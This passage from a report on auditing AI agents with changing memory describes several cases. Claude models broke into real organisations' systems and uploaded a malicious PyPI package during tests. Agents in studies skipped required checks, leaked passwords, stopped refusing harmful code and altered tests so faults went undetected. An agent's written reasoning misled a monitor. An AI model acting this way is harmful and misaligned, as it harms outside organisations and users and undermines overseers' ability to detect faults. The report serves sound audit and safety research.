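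On-site inspection protects data without destroying it, but the auditor depends on the holder for access. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI selected about 1,300 transcripts, stated that they were unredacted, and supplied more data on request. To test whether the set was complete, METR took 100 random messages between the agents and looked in the transcripts for the actions that produced them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

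METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but could not measure how often that model would do it again. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but not the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it.

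### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, based mainly on its own records.

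Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. An outsider given only the transcripts from the first search could not have found the fourth incident.

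Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, sometimes edited them, and had the models continue without restoring the original environments. In longer continuations, another Claude model imitated the tools. Anthropic also asked the models questions partway through and examined their activations.

In the logs, one unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, which looked reassuring. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

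In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python collection PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet simulated. Anthropic tested continuations from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that the internet might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, as before. When a tool's output included an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

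In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The evidence for this has limits because the continuations started from transcripts that already contained bad behaviour, the simulated tools were imperfect, and AI graders classified most of the results.

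An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the software that reviews its log. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it. An auditor who uses AI to search a large log should therefore run the search twice, once with the agent's reasoning included and once with it removed.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's quotations and timeline against it. They cannot repeat the analysis of activations without the weights, re-run the unreleased model, or verify the search of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

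Outsiders need this access to check one custodian's account against another's. Irregular describes a test in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain, and some models attacked the real site. It does not name the customer that first disclosed the problem, but dates the disclosure to 30 July. The case closely resembles one of Anthropic's, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Irregular writes that the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic writes that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. These statements could both be true of the same prompt, but an outsider cannot check, because the transcript Anthropic published is from a different case, the PyPI incident.

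## Does an audit finding still hold after the agent's memory has changed?

Suppose the auditor has established what happened on 2 March and how often the restored March agent pays a doubtful invoice. By the time the manufacturer's managers read the report, the agent has handled thousands more invoices and rewritten many of its notes.

The event finding, that the agent paid €18,400 after reading the February note, still holds whatever notes are added later. New evidence about the run itself could overturn it, such as proof that someone falsified a log entry. The tendency finding about the March agent also stays true, because it describes a fixed state. Using it to predict what today's agent will do requires evidence that the new memory makes no difference to the tasks in question.

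### What a clean test proves

Suppose the auditor copies today's memory, gives the agent 40 test invoices, called probes, and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

The auditor can therefore report a rate of at most about 7.2%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 clean probes.

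Repeating the same probes adds little evidence about how often an agent fails. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested whether agents would repeat false claims planted in emails. One memory design passed all 14 probes three times each. Spencer calculates the upper bound on its failure rate from the 14 probes rather than the 42 trials, and gets about 19%. That figure is still optimistic, because the probes came from similar templates and may fail together.

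The 7.2% applies only to one snapshot and to invoices drawn the same way as the probes. If the agent writes one more note tonight, such as "the user does not want to confirm payments", the violation rate tomorrow could be 0% or 80%, and the 40 results can't rule out either. Only experiments can show how much such changes usually matter.

### Measuring the effect of a growing memory

Counting an agent's violations month by month is a poor way to find out whether its memory is making it worse. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had email agents work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company approaching collapse. Violations accumulated both for agents with a memory and for an agent without one. The emails had become more frequent and more sensitive, so the trend over time could not isolate the effect of memory.

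Their protocol keeps the probes fixed and changes only the memory:

1. Reset the agent and its memory.
2. Let it process the first ℓ interactions from a stream of ordinary office work.
3. Give it 40 fixed probes in read-only mode, so that the probes leave nothing in its memory.
4. Give the same probes to the same model with no memory, a condition called NullMemory.
5. Repeat with 200 more interactions.

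A response counts as a memory-induced violation only if it meets three conditions. A judging model finds it unsafe, the NullMemory response to the same probe is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the memory returned. Write U = 1 if all three hold and U = 0 otherwise. The violation rate for memory design *a* after ℓ interactions is then

q_a(ℓ) = (1/40) × the sum of U_a(x, ℓ) over the 40 probes x

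If six probes meet the conditions, the rate is 0.15. The comparison with NullMemory excludes probes that the model would have handled badly even without memory. But each probe gets only one run with memory and one without, so chance can still create or hide a violation.

The researchers invented two streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, and also used Enron mailboxes. They compared eight memory designs: full memory, short-term memory, long-term memory, Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree.

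The rate rose as the memory grew for most designs. Designs that searched widely through old material, or often returned summaries, rose the most and reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for "European staff", and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Short-term memory, which favours recent exchanges, stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On Enron, the rates were lower, but the designs ranked in the same order.

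To test whether the rise came from the order of the interactions rather than their number, the researchers shuffled the stream in blocks of 50, then shuffled every interaction individually. The upward trend largely persisted in both tests, and the rate for short-term memory stayed comparatively low. The rate for MemTree, which arranges memories in a tree, was much lower after the full shuffle. The amount of stored content therefore mattered most, but order also mattered for some designs.

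These rates are a poor estimate of how often a deployed agent misbehaves, because the researchers chose difficult probes. From a pilot, they kept harmless-looking requests on which at least one memory design had produced a violation. A randomly chosen set showed the same upward trend at lower rates, which suggests that the selection did not cause the trend.

The judging model also inflated the rates. Human annotators checked 855 pairs of responses and confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it had flagged. They found none that it had missed. For the registrar, about seven in ten flags were wrong. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such mistakes raise the rate equally at every memory size and so cannot produce a trend. That is plausible, but their tables break the mistakes down only by dataset and type, not by memory size. One common mistake was to flag a student's own data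 as a leak when it was returned to that student, and a larger memory may create more chances for that mistake.

### When the added memories are harmless

The same researchers ran a second test on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's own computer with access to files and passwords. These agents keep their memory in plain text files. Each of the 20 probes combined a routine developer task with a note the agent had written earlier, describing a workflow that exposed passwords. They then added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Every password was a unique string, so software could search for it in the agent's answers, files and tool log without a judging model.

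The violation rate rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference of four probes out of 20. The dangerous note was there from the start, so an auditor who checks only for new dangerous notes could miss this kind of change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory draws the model's attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about configuration make passwords seem ordinary. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

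### Sudden changes

A gradual rise would give an auditor some warning, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a case with no warning. They call it misevolution when an agent changes itself, through its memory or otherwise, in ways nobody intended. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that was built on Qwen2.5-72B and stored its past actions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test queries.

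An audit of one agent at round 50 would have been out of date within ten rounds. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way of getting good ratings.

This is one simulation with one model, and ten queries give only a rough estimate. Even if all ten came back clean, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Based on the logs, the refund is a likely cause, but the researchers do not report repeating the run without it, which an auditor would want for comparison.

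Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent before and after it built up a memory from three rounds of ordinary software problems. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Nothing in the memory concerned harmful requests, so an operator would have had little reason to repeat the earlier safety test.

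### The Memory Trap

A single new note in an agent's memory can be enough to invalidate an audit finding. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do small clean-up jobs for a developer, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model first asked for confirmation, the developer told it to stop asking. The model finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded this note into a new session with a high-stakes task, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. In one case, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

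Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of episodes. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the task set. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 5%.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors. The model may write a note that covers more situations than the user meant, or it may apply a note to situations its wording doesn't cover. The second error is harder to audit because an auditor cannot clear a note just by reading it. A judging model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction, but even notes it rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest.

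Another experiment varied the number of earlier sessions. Models repaired software tests that were out of date, which was the right thing to do, and kept notes about the work. They then faced 50 cases where the test was correct and the software had a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The table shows how often they changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault:

| Model | No memory | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
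|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Both Sonnet models changed after one session, Opus 4.7 changed somewhere between one and five sessions, and Opus 4.8 got worse and then better. No single number of sessions between audits would be safe for all four models. Each figure with memory comes from 600 episodes but only six notes, so some of the variation may reflect which notes the model happened to write.

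The study covers mostly one family of models, in short scenarios that the researchers designed to expose the problem. The notes also loaded automatically at the start of every session, whereas a searchable memory might never have returned them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly says that research on memory risks in general does not show that the problems are equally common in deployed systems, because the risk depends on how operators design and manage the memory.

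### When memory leaves safety unchanged or improves it

A changed memory can make an agent less safe, depending on the model and the field. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave 11 models prepared records of past successes in 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, while the other ten models became less safe in at least two fields.

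They also let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own standing instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks with hidden commands. Fewer attacks succeeded on each model than before. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B, but two of the models resisted only one more attack. Much of the popular discussion on the network was about security, which probably helped. An old finding can therefore also overstate an agent's vulnerability.

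### Do memory designs keep their ranking?

An operator may have chosen a memory design because it did best in an audit of a new agent. Spencer tested whether such rankings last, using invented chats and emails for six users over nine weeks. At weeks 3, 6 and 9, agents answered questions about what they should have known by then. The percentages of correct answers for three of the designs were:

| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
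|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of limited size | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Graph of facts with their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Combination of a graph and a summary | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |

The summary scored higher than the graph at week 3 but 12 points lower at week 9. It had dropped old material to stay within its size limit, and its score on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. An agent that read the full history still answered those questions almost perfectly, so the length of the history did not cause the drop.

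The reversal is fairly convincing for these users. When Spencer had a second judging model from another company regrade the answers, the graph gained on the summary for all six users. With so few users, the result only just reached conventional significance under the second judge (p = 0.031) and did not reach it under the original judge (p = 0.063).

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found this reversal in accuracy but no comparable one in violation rates, and short-term memory remained among the safest designs as the history grew. Together, the studies suggest a trade-off in which an agent that forgets has less old material to misuse but may also forget that a supplier's bank details need checking.

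### Should findings expire quickly?

The argument for letting findings expire quickly is that a small change can have a large effect, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes will. One session changed the Sonnet models, one rewarded refund apparently changed the service agent, and harmless notes about other work changed the agents on OpenClaw. On this view, a finding about an agent's tendencies applies only to the snapshot tested.

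The opposing argument is that an old finding can still hold, because a model reads only its context. If the model, harness and tools stay the same, a new memory can affect a task only by changing the context the harness builds (or by leaving something in a server's cache). If nobody has changed the notes on a supplier, the harness may build exactly the same context as before, and the old result then still applies. An operator can therefore extend a finding in three ways.

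If the harness keeps only the last 100 exchanges, older ones can no longer do harm directly. Each day's memory is then another sample of recent work, so tests on many past days provide some evidence about the next day, as long as the work stays similar. The flat curve for short-term memory supports this. However, a bad note in the last 100 exchanges can still do harm.

The auditor can pick 40 snapshots at random from the past year and run one new probe on each, instead of running all 40 on one snapshot. With no violations, the bound is again 7.2%, but it now applies to the average violation rate over the year. The rate in a particular week could be much higher. If the agent always misbehaved in 5% of the snapshots, the auditor would still have a 13% chance of missing all of them (0.95⁴⁰). The bound also doesn't cover any new kind of memory that the agent first acquires next year.

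**Monitoring retrieval.** Software can inspect what a memory search returns before the model reads it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for warning signs, such as details about the wrong person. It caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's. Judging from its other published scores, nearly half of its alarms were false in the medical stream and about six in ten were false in the registrar's.

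Such checks are difficult because a record can be relevant to a request and still be one the system should not use. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) gives examples of such records, including ones that belong to another person, that are out of date, or that somebody asked the system to forget. However, a question about the past may need the outdated record. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that accepts or rejects memories as a search returns them. It warns that the system can also suppress useful context, and recommends showing the reasons for each rejection.

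Letting the agent correct its own memory has had mixed results. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started agents with a mixture of correct and misleading memories, so it tests contaminated memory rather than ordinary accumulation. With safety instructions and a tool for correcting entries, one large Qwen model's rate of misled answers to first-round questions fell from 76.9% to 20.4%. On tasks where the misleading memories described how to use other tools, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 69.5%.

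A monitor can justify a longer interval between audits, but only if the auditor has measured how many violations the monitor misses. The monitor is also another part of the harness that may change.

### Date, amount or type of change

Operators can schedule the next audit by any of three measures:

| Audit again after | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time | Slow changes that nobody noticed, including outside ones | A harmful note written the day after the audit |
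| A fixed amount of new memory | Gradual effects of accumulation | A single influential note |
| Certain types of change | New rules, merged notes, a new model or search method | Changes that look unimportant |

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a version based on time. An agent's certified score decays exponentially from the day of its last certification, and random spot checks catch faster deterioration. On each day, the probability of a check is

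1 − e^(−μd)

where d is the number of days since the last audit and μ is higher for agents with more authority. With μ = 0.01, the probability is 1% on the first day and 26% on the thirtieth. Random timing makes it harder for an operator to prepare for an audit. But the formula treats an agent that sat idle for a month in the same way as one that processed 4,000 invoices.

The amount of new memory is a better guide to gradual accumulation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested at intervals of 200 interactions, but they do not claim that findings remain valid that long. The type of change is the best guide to sudden effects, provided the rule for when to retest is simple. Narrow-looking notes can be as harmful as broad ones, so testing every new permission or standing rule is safer than asking someone to judge which ones matter. Because the measures miss different things, they work best together.

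### Restarting the proof at every change

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical answer to a closely related question. They study shortcuts, which are results that an agent has worked out in several steps and saved for later. The system has to decide when to trust a shortcut and when a change in the underlying facts has made it wrong.

A new shortcut starts its trial with a score of 1. On randomly chosen queries, the system also works out the answer from scratch, and a verifier grades both answers. The score rises when the shortcut is more useful than fresh reasoning and falls when it is less useful. The system adopts the shortcut once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. A shortcut that is no better than fresh reasoning has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it, however long the trial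 lasts.

When a notice arrives that the relevant facts have changed, the score goes back to 1. Restarting again and again would give a bad shortcut many chances, so the *j*-th trial uses a smaller risk:

δⱼ = 6δ/(π²j²)

For δ = 5%, the first three trials get risks of about 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%, with thresholds of 33, 132 and 296. All the risks in the series add up to exactly 5%, so the chance of newly trusting a shortcut that is no better than fresh reasoning is at most δ within any period between changes.

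When Zhou and colleagues scored only the answers in tests with five models, they found no such mistake in 5,779 periods. A separate detector retires trusted shortcuts that start to fail. The system gave no outdated answers when it received a notice for every change. Per 10,000 queries, it gave 13 outdated answers with notices for 80% of changes, 28 with notices for 50% and 66 with no notices. Without the detector, those figures were 125, 325 and 810.

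The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The verifier always marks answers correctly.
- Notices cover every relevant change, including changes in the fresh reasoning.
- The system picks queries for checking at random, with known probabilities.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were factual questions and programs with exact tests. There is no such test for whether an agent should have phoned a supplier, although an auditor can write probes with clear right answers.

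For a safety audit, the most useful part is the cost of restarting. Suppose the auditor wants to establish that an agent handles 99% of probes safely, and to tell it apart from one that handles only 93% safely. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the number of checked tasks needed is about

ln(1/δ) / KL = 3.00/0.0424 = 71

where KL measures how much one result typically helps to distinguish the two rates. If relevant changes arrive at random, once per 500 checked tasks on average, the agent is past its trial for e^(−71/500), or 87%, of the time. With a change every 50 tasks, this drops to 24%. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and when δ is very small, no equally safe method can do substantially better in the worst case.

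If every write to the purchasing agent's memory restarted the audit, the audit would almost never finish. The manufacturer therefore has to list the changes that do restart it, and the guarantee holds only if the list includes every change that matters.

### A re-audit schedule for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer could keep 60 fixed probes: 40 ordinary invoices, drawn at random from past ones and disguised, and 20 doubtful ones involving a change of bank. Each test uses a read-only copy of the memory and an imitation bank. With 200 invoices a day, the schedule might look like this:

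| Trigger | Test | Live payments until it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Repeat the memory searches for all 60 probes, without the model, and list the changed results | Continue |
| 1,000 new invoices, about a week | All 60 probes, with the memory and without it | Continue |
| A new permission, a standing rule or praise for an exception | All 60 probes | Use the memory without the new note |
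| A merge or clean-up of notes | The 20 doubtful invoices and any probe whose search results changed | Use the old notes |
| A new model, harness, memory design or search method | Full audit with 300 new probes | A person approves every new account |
| Three months since the last full audit, or a randomly chosen day each quarter | Full audit with 300 new probes | Continue |
| A harmful payment | Take a snapshot, then run a full audit | A person approves every new account |

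The weekly test takes 120 runs for every 1,000 real invoices, so it adds roughly 12% to the cost of running the model. Using a fixed set of probes makes it easy to compare weeks, but developers may gradually tune the agent to pass them, so the full audits use new ones.

The manufacturer will want to rely on several full audits together, but each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can grow with each audit. Zhou and colleagues' series of shrinking risks can also limit this overall chance. If all 300 probes are clean each time, the first audit gives an upper bound of about 1.2% and the fourth gives 2.1%. The bounds get looser, but all of them hold together with at least 95% probability. They apply only to the snapshots tested, so the manufacturer relies on the smaller tests to notice a change between audits.

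Under this schedule, the clean-up of 9 March triggers a test before its summary replaces the February note. Suppose the agent pays 3 of the 20 doubtful invoices with the old notes and 9 with the new summary. The increase is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 57 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but the manufacturer loses almost nothing by rejecting the merge, and the agent then keeps the sentence saying that nobody has phoned the supplier. The 3 payments with the old notes are a separate problem, which the manufacturer should fix by adding the phone-call rule to its payment function.
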